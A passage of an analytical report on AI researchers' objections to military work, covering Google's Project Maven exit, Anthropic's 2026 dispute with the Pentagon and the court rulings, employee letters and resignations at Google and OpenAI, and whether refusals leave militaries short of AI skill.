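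Belfield quoted Hassabis, who had advised AI researchers in 2019 to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. Six years later, Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing Google's new principles. Belfield was unsure that researchers' advantage would last. He expected universities to train many more specialists, and thought companies might need less skill as they moved from researching AI to deploying it. He also doubted that a larger community would stay as united.

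One of Belfield's examples fits his theory well. In April 2018, 50 researchers threatened to stop collaborating with KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous-weapons project with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. It needed the researchers' collaboration and gave up very little by making the promise.

Contract value helps explain the corporate cases too. Suppose each specialist who leaves costs a company $1 million in recruitment and lost work. Fifteen departures would then cost Google as much as its initial revenue from Maven, while it would take 480 to match the original headset contract and 600 to match half of Nimbus. About a dozen people left over Maven, but Google had hoped for far more than $15 million from it, so these resignations alone probably weren't enough to change its mind. Its managers must also have worried about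 publicity, future recruitment or more resignations.

Skilled engineers were in great demand in both 2018 and 2019, so the labour market can't explain why Google gave in and Microsoft didn't. A much larger share of Google's staff had signed protest letters, and Microsoft had already defended military work in public, so retreating would have been more embarrassing. By 2024, the weaker labour market may have mattered more. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had reduced workers' influence. She also said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder.

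Managers' greater willingness to dismiss protesters probably discouraged others from protesting. But the comparison with 2018 is imperfect, because the Maven campaigners mostly signed a letter, while the people Google dismissed in 2024 had, by Google's account, disrupted offices. If employees had staged a ten-hour occupation in 2018, Google might have dismissed them too.

Whether staff can credibly threaten to leave also matters. Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. That makes the threat believable, but leaving hurts an employer only if the project needs the people who leave. Google's engineers were developing Maven's software with the military during the protest. Nimbus relied much more on cloud services that Google was already selling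 to other customers, so it could continue even if some of the people who had built them resigned. Objectors also had fewer places to go, since Amazon shared the Nimbus contract and Microsoft sold cloud services to the Israeli military.

Being hard to replace now protects fewer employees. In July 2026, 4,500 Google workers signed a petition for protection against layoffs, slightly more than the number reported to have signed the Maven letter (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026). The next month, Google cut 52 jobs in Washington state in the same week that it lost four star AI researchers (Stan, *Google layoffs hit 52 jobs in Washington state*, 2026). Managers might now worry more about a few such researchers privately refusing military work than about thousands of signatures from engineers they are prepared to lose.

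## What happened in 2026 when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and declared it a security risk, and the two sides were still in court in November. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to refuse too, but OpenAI made a deal within hours and Google followed two months later. The protests made some Pentagon officials wary of Google for a while, but there is little sign that they improved the terms Google signed, and few people publicly resigned over them.

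### The two red lines

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already relaxed its usual rules for the Pentagon, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

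In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two red lines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. He thought Claude was too unreliable to run lethal weapons on its own. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't protect people from them. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

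Amodei objected to some military work, but not all of it. Most respondents to the older surveys would probably have made a similar distinction.

Defence officials said they had no plans for mass surveillance or for rushing autonomous weapons into use. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reported that they mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security. They also worried that Anthropic might question a use of Claude at a critical moment, which Anthropic denied.

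Michael later gave the court two examples. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. But if Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, the worry was reasonable, because a commander shouldn't have to phone a supplier for permission during an attack.

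The Pentagon's position also has a good democratic argument behind it, because voters can remove a government that misuses its army but can't remove Amodei. But companies can usually refuse to sell a product for a use they think it's unfit for, and the buyer can go elsewhere. The argument therefore gave the Pentagon a good reason to change suppliers, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic.

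### The threats and the designation

On 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would have a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

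Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. That designation is an official finding that a supplier endangers security, and it restricts the supplier's use in government contracts. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

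Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The US government had previously applied the designation only to foreign companies, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

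Losing the Pentagon agreement itself cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, about 0.5% of its annualised revenue that March. Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors was much more dangerous because many large companies have military contracts. Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Government lawyers later retreated from the ban. They told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

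### The court rulings

Hegseth made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Judge temporarily blocked the designation under the older law |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Judges refused to suspend the designation under a 2018 law |
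| 27 August | California | Judge ruled the first designation and the wider bans illegal |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Judges upheld the second designation by 2–1 |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. In the California case, the government relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a war. The government backed away from this claim after Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

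Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust, based on the company's statements to the press and its criticism of the Pentagon's views on AI. She ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also pointed out that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model, and cited press reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

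The 2018 law is broader because it covers sabotage or manipulation by any person, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for considering Claude a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that both had suggested at a hearing in May that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be reason enough. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

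Unpredictability is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic, because the models the Pentagon bought from other companies are unpredictable too. Distrust is specific to Anthropic, but if it is enough on its own, almost any supplier that argues with the Pentagon could be treated as a security risk. Anthropic made a similar point when it asked for a rehearing, saying the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

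By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected it to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and other labs have reason to fear the same treatment if they refuse its terms.

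### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Employees of Google and OpenAI began signing a joint letter on 26 February, the day before Anthropic's deadline. They asked both companies to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers checked that signatories worked, or had worked, at one of the two companies, and let them stay anonymous in public.

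| Date in 2026 | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 176 | 47 | 223 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| 10 March | Not reported | Not reported | Nearly 900 |

The first count comes from Lee (2026), the second from *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) and the third from Nolan. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost 1,000. The number tripled in a day and then grew much more slowly, so most people willing to sign probably did so in the first weekend.

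The 573 signatories from Google were about 0.3% of its roughly 187,000 employees. OpenAI employed several thousand people, and if it had 5,000, its 93 signatories were nearly 2% of them. When the letter had just over 450 signatures, about half were anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. This suggests that many signatories feared trouble at work, and others who agreed may have been too worried to sign.

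The signatories were trying to solve a coordination problem. They wrote that the Pentagon was dividing the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

A simple example shows when they would be right. Suppose that two labs must each accept or refuse the Pentagon's terms, and that each values the possible outcomes like this:

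| | The other lab refuses | The other lab accepts |
|---|---|---|
| This lab refuses | 3 | −4 |
| This lab accepts | 2 | 1 |

Both labs do best if both refuse, because the Pentagon needs at least one of them and must then agree to limits. But a lab that refuses alone loses the business and may face punishment. If *p* is the chance that the other lab refuses, refusing is the better choice when

3p − 4(1 − p) > 2p + 1(1 − p)

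which means that *p* must be above 5/6, or about 83%. Two labs that both want limits could therefore both give in because neither is confident enough in the other. A public letter could help by making each more confident.

The letter can't solve the problem if a lab gains more by taking its rival's business. Suppose that accepting while the other lab refuses is worth 4 instead of 2. Accepting is then better whatever the other lab does, so knowing its rival's position doesn't change a lab's choice.

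What happened fits this second case better. Anthropic refused in public on 26 February. The same evening, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that OpenAI had the same red lines. The two companies therefore had a good idea of each other's position, but OpenAI still made a deal the next day. AI companies couldn't have formed a completely united front anyway, because Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, although officials didn't consider its model, Grok, a full replacement for Claude. The companies also learned from the signatures what some of their employees wanted, but not what a rival's managers would do.

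### OpenAI's deal

Altman told staff that he would seek a contract for classified work that excluded uses that were "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. According to a source quoted by Axios, OpenAI wanted to enforce this partly by running its models only in the cloud, not on weapons themselves, and by having researchers with security clearances track how the military used the models. If the Pentagon agreed to these terms, OpenAI would have more ways to detect misuse than Anthropic had.

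OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, and said the contract protected the same red lines. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since he had just lost the business to OpenAI, but according to Alex Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, some outside analysts also found wide loopholes in the wording.

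If OpenAI's contract really contains Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon was willing to accept them from a supplier it liked better. Amodei believed the Pentagon treated Anthropic differently because he had supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. If the limits merely restate existing law, OpenAI made the concession that Anthropic had refused to make, since Amodei's objection was that the law allowed too much.

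Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned from OpenAI in March over the deal, said that surveillance and lethal autonomy were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". She was partly objecting to the speed of the deal, which OpenAI signed about a day after Altman's memo. On 10 March, Nolan reported that OpenAI had lost "at least one" employee over the controversy, but named no one besides Kalinowski.

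### The court brief by rival employees

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it. They warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. The most prominent signatory was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, had persuaded Dean to sign and recruited eight of the lab's 18 signatories. Microsoft also filed a brief. Turner had urged Google's lawyers to do the same, but Google did not.

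The brief probably made little difference in court. Judge Lin based her ruling mainly on the government's own statements and records, and the D.C. Circuit received arguments from the same employees and ruled against Anthropic.

The brief had a clearer effect on the Pentagon. The New York Times reported on 18 March that some officials hesitated to rely on Google, partly because staff protests had led it to drop Project Maven in 2018. A former official said the brief had added to these worries. This was a success, if a temporary one, for employees who wanted to keep Gemini out of classified work, but Google's managers may have concluded that outspoken employees cost the company sales.

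### Google's deal

*Why I Left Google DeepMind* is the most detailed account of an attempt to change a lab's policy from inside. It is only Turner's version of events, and he is openly angry with several of the people in it. But he gives dates, publishes the contract terms he proposed and admits facts that weaken his case.

Turner assumed Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned. He thought it might back down if Dean threatened to leave, because Dean co-led the Gemini project and would be extremely hard to replace. Dean had also signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, as had DeepMind and its co-founders. Turner preferred to depend on one person because a group would have trouble coordinating if Google offered large bonuses to a few members, since the rest would no longer know who was still prepared to leave.

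About 250 people in DeepMind and Google Research signed Turner's petition to Dean. The Decoder cited an earlier press report of more than 100 signatures. If those two divisions employ 10,000 people in total, 2.5% of them signed, a much larger share than the joint letter drew from all Google employees.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for limits that he thought Google could defend. A seven-member body would review government contracts, and two of its members would come from the cloud division, which sold those contracts. The body could delay a contract for at most ten days, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule it. But Google would have to report each time he did so to its AI staff in a yearly report. Turner gave the proposal to Dean on 17 March and sent it to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, on 1 April. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy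 staff, who did not give him an assessment before Google signed.

Senior managers kept telling Turner that Google would never accept "all lawful uses". He predicted in a memo that it would, partly because it had many government contracts to lose and faced antitrust cases that left it vulnerable to pressure from the administration. He also looked for help outside Google, and at a conference in Paris in February, leaders of an association for safe and ethical AI promised to poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic. He says the poll never took place.

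In late April, more than 600 Google employees signed a request for Pichai to reject all classified work. Over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner signed too, although he thought a ban on all classified work went too far. On 27 April, news broke of Google's deal with the Pentagon, which put Gemini on classified networks for any lawful use. Turner says the contract's wording about what the military "should not" do isn't binding.

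Google told Business Insider that the deal merely amended an existing contract. Even if that is accurate, the amendment was important. Google can in principle check how a customer uses its model on an ordinary cloud service, but it probably can't on a classified network, which normally has no connection to the company's own systems.

Hassabis defended the deal to staff, arguing that Google must work with governments to help democratic values prevail. He also said that Google's AI principles hadn't changed, and that it accepts work when the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. Google gave the BBC a similar answer later that year. Turner replied that Google had deleted its promises on weapons and surveillance in 2025, and that it can't weigh the harms of uses it will never hear about.

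Turner's second point is hard to answer, though he mentions that Google also stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review. So the review process can block a project with an obvious purpose, but it can do much less about a general-purpose model once Google has agreed to allow every lawful use.

### Resignations and the union

Turner left Google after the deal. He had no new job when he published his account in July, and said he had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He gave up his pay without a better offer, which makes his departure unusually good evidence of a moral preference. He also said he would probably have stayed only a few months longer if Google had refused the deal.

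At that point, Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, the Google director René Mayrhofer. Mayrhofer had called his decision "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*).

Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind in October, about six months after the Pentagon deal. She had joined in 2023 to work on AI for routing power through electricity grids, and began to doubt the company when she learned about its cloud contract with Israel. Biddle reported that she stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, by combining sick leave and holiday. By October, her objections went beyond military contracts, and she wrote to colleagues that she no longer expected DeepMind's technology to benefit society. A better Pentagon contract probably wouldn't have kept her at that point, though it might have in April.

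Four people, or 0.002% of Google's staff, publicly cited its military work among their reasons for leaving: Turner, Mayrhofer, Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who also left in October. About a dozen people, or 0.014%, resigned over Project Maven. Both counts exclude people who left for the same reason without saying so publicly.

Dean left in August to start a company. Turner praised him for honouring his pledge but acknowledged that nothing public links his departure to the Pentagon deal. The new company is another possible reason for leaving, so his exit is poor evidence of a moral motive. Other problems were also pushing people out of DeepMind. Employees told Fortune (2026) about delayed models and the loss of well-known colleagues, as well as the fight over defence contracts.

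Some DeepMind staff in London stayed and organised. On 5 May, they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* (2026) reported that they also wanted Google to be more open about where its AI goes.

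Union recognition alone would probably not achieve this. When British law compels a company to recognise a union, the company only has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss military contracts too, but it has little reason to. The union could still give objectors a safer way to find each other and speak as a group, which anonymous signatories seem to lack.

### What voice and exit changed

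The terms of military AI contracts moved towards the Pentagon's position during the dispute.

| Company | Before the dispute | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classified use, with binding limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Cancelled contracts and exclusion from Pentagon systems |
| OpenAI | Unclassified use | Classified use, with the same two limits according to OpenAI and wide loopholes according to critics |
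| Google | Unclassified use, reportedly for all lawful purposes | Classified use for all lawful purposes, with non-binding "should not" wording |

OpenAI's staff may have had some influence. Altman wrote his memo about red lines on the day the joint letter appeared, and promised to consult OpenAI's safety teams and hold an all-staff meeting. He had reason to fear losing more people to Anthropic. But he also had a commercial reason to reassure the public, so it is hard to know how much the letter contributed.

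Employee protesters at Google had less support than in 2018. The 600 signatories in April were about 0.3% of the staff, compared with about 5% for the letter against Maven. The gap is partly because the Maven letter circulated for weeks, and probably also because of the dismissals in 2024.

Refusing had also become much more expensive. Google's managers had just seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. If each resignation cost $1 million, as in the earlier example, losing a contract as large as Anthropic's would cost more than 200 resignations, even without any punishment for refusing. Even a protest as big as the one in 2018 might have failed against that threat.

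Nobody really tested Turner's idea that one irreplaceable person could have stopped the deal. Turner doesn't believe Dean threatened to leave over it, and Dean's public actions give no sign that he did. Pichai tried to keep Dean when Dean later resigned, so a threat in March might have had some influence.

Moral preferences had their largest effect at Anthropic, where the people who held them ran the company. Amodei was the chief executive, so he could refuse the Pentagon's terms himself, without having to persuade a boss as Google's employees had to persuade Sundar Pichai. He may have expected to lose researchers if he gave in, since many had joined because of the company's stated values. But the reasons he gave the Pentagon were about Claude's reliability, gaps in the law and why he and his co-founders had started Anthropic.

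## Do researchers' objections leave militaries short of AI skill?

The US military is short of AI specialists, but researchers' objections seem to be a fairly small part of the reason. It pays far less than frontier labs, has cut its own staff and buys much of its AI from companies. When one company has refused military work, others have taken it over. Refusals have delayed the Pentagon and made extra work for it, but we found no major programme that they stopped.

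### The Pentagon's own staff

The Pentagon doesn't know how many AI specialists it has. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the department couldn't fully identify its AI workforce or say which posts needed AI skills. The department later promised to label these jobs in its personnel data by September 2026, but a year before that deadline it had given GAO no update. Without a count, nobody can say how large the shortage is or how much of it comes from moral objections.

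Pay is an obstacle because US law caps most federal civilian salaries at just under $200,000. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, a researcher would need a moral term of 1.61 to leave a $1 million job for one paying $200,000, so even researchers who badly want to serve their country would mostly stay where they are. Ben Kohlmann, the Navy's assistant secretary for manpower, acknowledged having "limited financial levers" compared with private companies (Harper, 2026, *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*).

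The government has also been shedding staff for reasons unrelated to researchers' moral objections. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's civilian workforce fell from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026. Hegseth ordered the office that oversees weapons testing to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, though its staffing later partly recovered.

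Vacancies are harder to interpret. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The department then had 378 uses of AI (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, October 2026), or 126 for each person in the office. Researchers who worry about military AI might be drawn to these jobs, or they might distrust the employer too much to apply. Low pay alone could also explain the vacancies.

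Several senior posts may also be unfilled at the Pentagon's central AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, according to an anonymous source who spoke to Vincent (2026) for *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The Pentagon wouldn't confirm who was running Maven.

The military can also train people it already employs. In October 2025, the Army created a career field for AI and machine-learning officers and invited serving officers to transfer into it, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Researchers' objections hardly affect this route, because people who have chosen a military career are unlikely to refuse military AI work on principle. But the Army hasn't disclosed how many officers it wants, and a retrained officer can't replace someone who has trained frontier models.

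### Defence companies and Maven after Google

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, recruit people who know what they are joining. Anduril ran a recruiting campaign in 2025 with the slogan "Don't Work at Anduril". Someone who objects to weapons probably won't apply to either company, so both face much less risk of an employee revolt than Google does.

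They don't seem to match frontier labs on pay. Palantir's accounts for 2024 show about $692 million of share-based pay for 3,936 employees, an average of roughly $176,000 each, compared with the $1.5 million average reported for OpenAI in 2025. But Palantir's shares more than doubled in 2025, so staff who kept theirs did much better than the average suggests.

Palantir gained the most from Google's departure from Project Maven. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, reports that Google's algorithms stayed in use after its contract ended in 2019. Another company maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. DatacenterDynamics reported that Microsoft had by then begun similar work under contracts worth about $30 million, and that Amazon followed in 2020 with about $20 million.

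Palantir had started work in 2018 on a display for Maven's detections. This became the Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map and lets users choose a target and a weapon to strike it. Someone who worked on the project told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life", because the company's Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down.

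The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The system had more than 20,000 users then, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 in 2026, based partly on Palantir's own claims about growth. In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. If that comparison is fair, the Army saved far more labour by using the software than it could have lost from a few hundred refusals.

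Kraus calls Google's exit a major setback, but Maven had serious problems while Google was still involved. Special forces in Somalia found an early version useless and disconnected it. Even after it became somewhat useful, more than half of its detections were wrong. Its breakthrough came in 2022, when American officers used it to pass possible targets to Ukraine. Nobody seems to have estimated how much sooner that would have happened with Google's help.

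After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, one member of the Maven team wrote that they would have been alive if Google's resistance had not delayed AI for drone video. His claim is possible but speculative. The military had mistaken an aid worker for a terrorist and water containers for explosives. Software that labels people and vehicles might have drawn attention to the children nearby, but it wouldn't have revealed who the man was.

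Google's exit may also have raised costs by leaving fewer suppliers. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) reports that the Pentagon published a notice in 2023 justifying its purchase of Palantir's Maven software without competition. A buyer with only one possible supplier can't bargain hard. But Google had been building image-recognition software, so it might not have become a rival to Palantir.

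### Frontier labs and the eight agreements

Defence companies still depend on frontier labs for language models. Palantir's Maven Smart System ran on Anthropic's Claude because Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified networks. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 therefore also affected Maven.

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies. Its announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, says the companies will deploy their AI on two tiers of classified networks for "lawful operational use", but gives no contract values. It also says that the department wants to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier, and that 1.3 million people had used its AI portal, GenAI.mil, in five months.

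Of these eight companies, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which supplies Grok, have frontier models. The other five, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, mainly offer chips, cloud services or less capable models. If staff at OpenAI and Google had persuaded both companies to refuse, the Pentagon would have had to rely heavily on Grok. But with three suppliers, it can carry on without any one of them. If each had an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance of all three refusing would be 0.8%. The real chance is probably higher, since one scandal could turn staff at all three against the work.

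President Trump had given agencies six months to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon slightly overran that deadline. On 10 September, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). All the Maven work had moved months earlier. Some of the groundwork already existed, because Google had said in May 2025 that its cloud was approved to run Gemini on secret networks (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*).

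The switch took engineering time, and Michael had said that he couldn't easily "just turn on a few other models". We found no estimate of its financial cost. The refusal may not have interrupted service, since the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it installed the replacements.

It's also unclear whether the military ended up with worse models. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but he had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and so had good reason to praise the substitutes. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But this official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, and was comparing Claude with an unclassified portal. Nobody has published a fair test, which would give each model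 the same military tasks and tools.

### Part-time officers

In 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI into Detachment 201, whose members serve part-time and can keep their civilian jobs. A second group joined in June 2026, bringing the detachment to seven members, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). The new members include Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research lab and said that people with relevant experience "have a duty to offer their service".

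Members sign an eight-year contract and must serve at least 112 hours a year, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). If all seven served the minimum, they would provide 784 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job. At ordinary reserve rates, each would earn only several thousand dollars a year, so pay can't be much of an attraction, though contacts and prestige might be.

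The tech executives in the Army's Detachment 201 have advised it on munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and defences against drones. The Army limits what they can do because their companies sell to the military. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, can't work on any AI programme in his Army role, an Army official told DefenseScoop (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026). The rule makes sense, but it stops him from working on the subject he probably knows best.

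The Navy's version attracted about 300 applications for ten places. This is good evidence that some successful technologists want to serve, at least when they can keep their jobs. The Navy was looking for founders and chief executives with many kinds of technical skill, so we don't know how many applicants were AI researchers. The posts were also part-time, so we can't infer much about how many people would take an 80% pay cut to serve full-time.

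The Army's direct commissions for younger technologists may provide more useful labour. People with three to five years' experience can join as lieutenants or captains and work in ordinary units. The Army has also cut the time needed to recruit them from more than 18 months to about six. This might bring in more people than an appeal to patriotism, since few good engineers will wait a year and a half for a job.

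### Would somebody else do the work anyway?

Researchers who accept military work despite moral doubts can argue that refusing does no good. The full argument has three premises:

1. If I refuse, somebody else will do the work.
2. That person will be as able as I am.
3. That person will be less careful.

If a researcher refuses a military job and an equally able person takes it, the refusal changes only who gets paid. If the replacement is also less careful, the refusal does harm, and a conscientious researcher should take the job.

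Others did the work after Google left Maven and after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but in both cases the work was a high priority and well funded. A small project that ends because nobody suitable will join it is unlikely to make the news, so the known cases probably make replacing those who refuse look easier than it is.

When a researcher refuses military work, the loss of skill depends on how many other people can do the job. Suppose 1,000 people qualify for military AI work and the Pentagon wants the best 100. In the CSET survey, 24% of respondents felt negative about Pentagon-funded work. If that share refused, and objectors were as able as everyone else, the Pentagon would have to go down to about the 132nd-best person to hire 100. That person is probably almost as good as the 100th. But if only five people understand a technique and two of them refuse, the loss could be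 serious. In practice, frontier labs outbid the Pentagon for most of the best 100 anyway.

Some evidence supports the claim that substitutes are less careful. In the Swiss laboratory experiments described earlier, the participants who had lied for money were the most willing to take dishonest work. Manson also found worrying attitudes inside Maven. One applicant, asked why they wanted the job, answered, "I want to reduce the non-American population". The team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered them the job. An influential team member liked to say that people who couldn't build AI talked about AI ethics, although he claimed he only meant that he feared badly performing AI more.

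Those people were on the early Maven team, so they didn't replace Google's objectors. Maven's staff also varied. Its first leader, Drew Cukor, gave some suppliers a book about rescuing Yazidi women from ISIS, because he thought better intelligence might have let the US rescue the women.

A careful researcher also needs some way to make the system safer. An engineer on Maven could reduce false detections or make the software show how uncertain it was. Someone who improves a general-purpose model has much less influence, because the lab often can't see what the military does with it. Safety then depends more on testers and commanders, and Hegseth has cut the testing office.

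A common reply to the replaceability argument is that refusal at least causes delay. Suppose a targeting system will be in use for five years before something replaces it. With a careful researcher, it causes ten mistaken strikes a year, and with a substitute, 12. If the researcher joins, there are 50 mistaken strikes in total. If refusing delays the system by six months, there are 54, and if it delays the system by a year, there are 48. Refusing reduces the total when

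delay ÷ planned time in use > 1 − (researcher's yearly harm ÷ substitute's yearly harm)

Here the delay must be longer than ten months to justify refusing the work. For a system in use for 20 years, it would have to be longer than three years and four months. Delay is therefore a weak reason to refuse work on a long-lived system, unless careful researchers make little difference to its safety.

This calculation counts only the harm the system does. If the system prevents more mistaken strikes than it causes, delaying it does harm, as the Maven team member argued about Kabul. A Google engineer who had opposed Maven complained to Manson that people always say such technology will save lives but "don't really specify how". One way is to spot civilians before a strike, but faster targeting may also lead commanders to order more strikes. The replaceability argument doesn't show whether the system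 does more good than harm, and a researcher who thinks it does has no need of the argument.

Refusals can also make military work more expensive, but mainly for employers that need to hire some of the objectors. Palantir and Anduril mostly don't need to, so their extra cost is probably small. It could be larger for a frontier lab, which can't easily separate the people who build its civilian products from those whose work the military uses.

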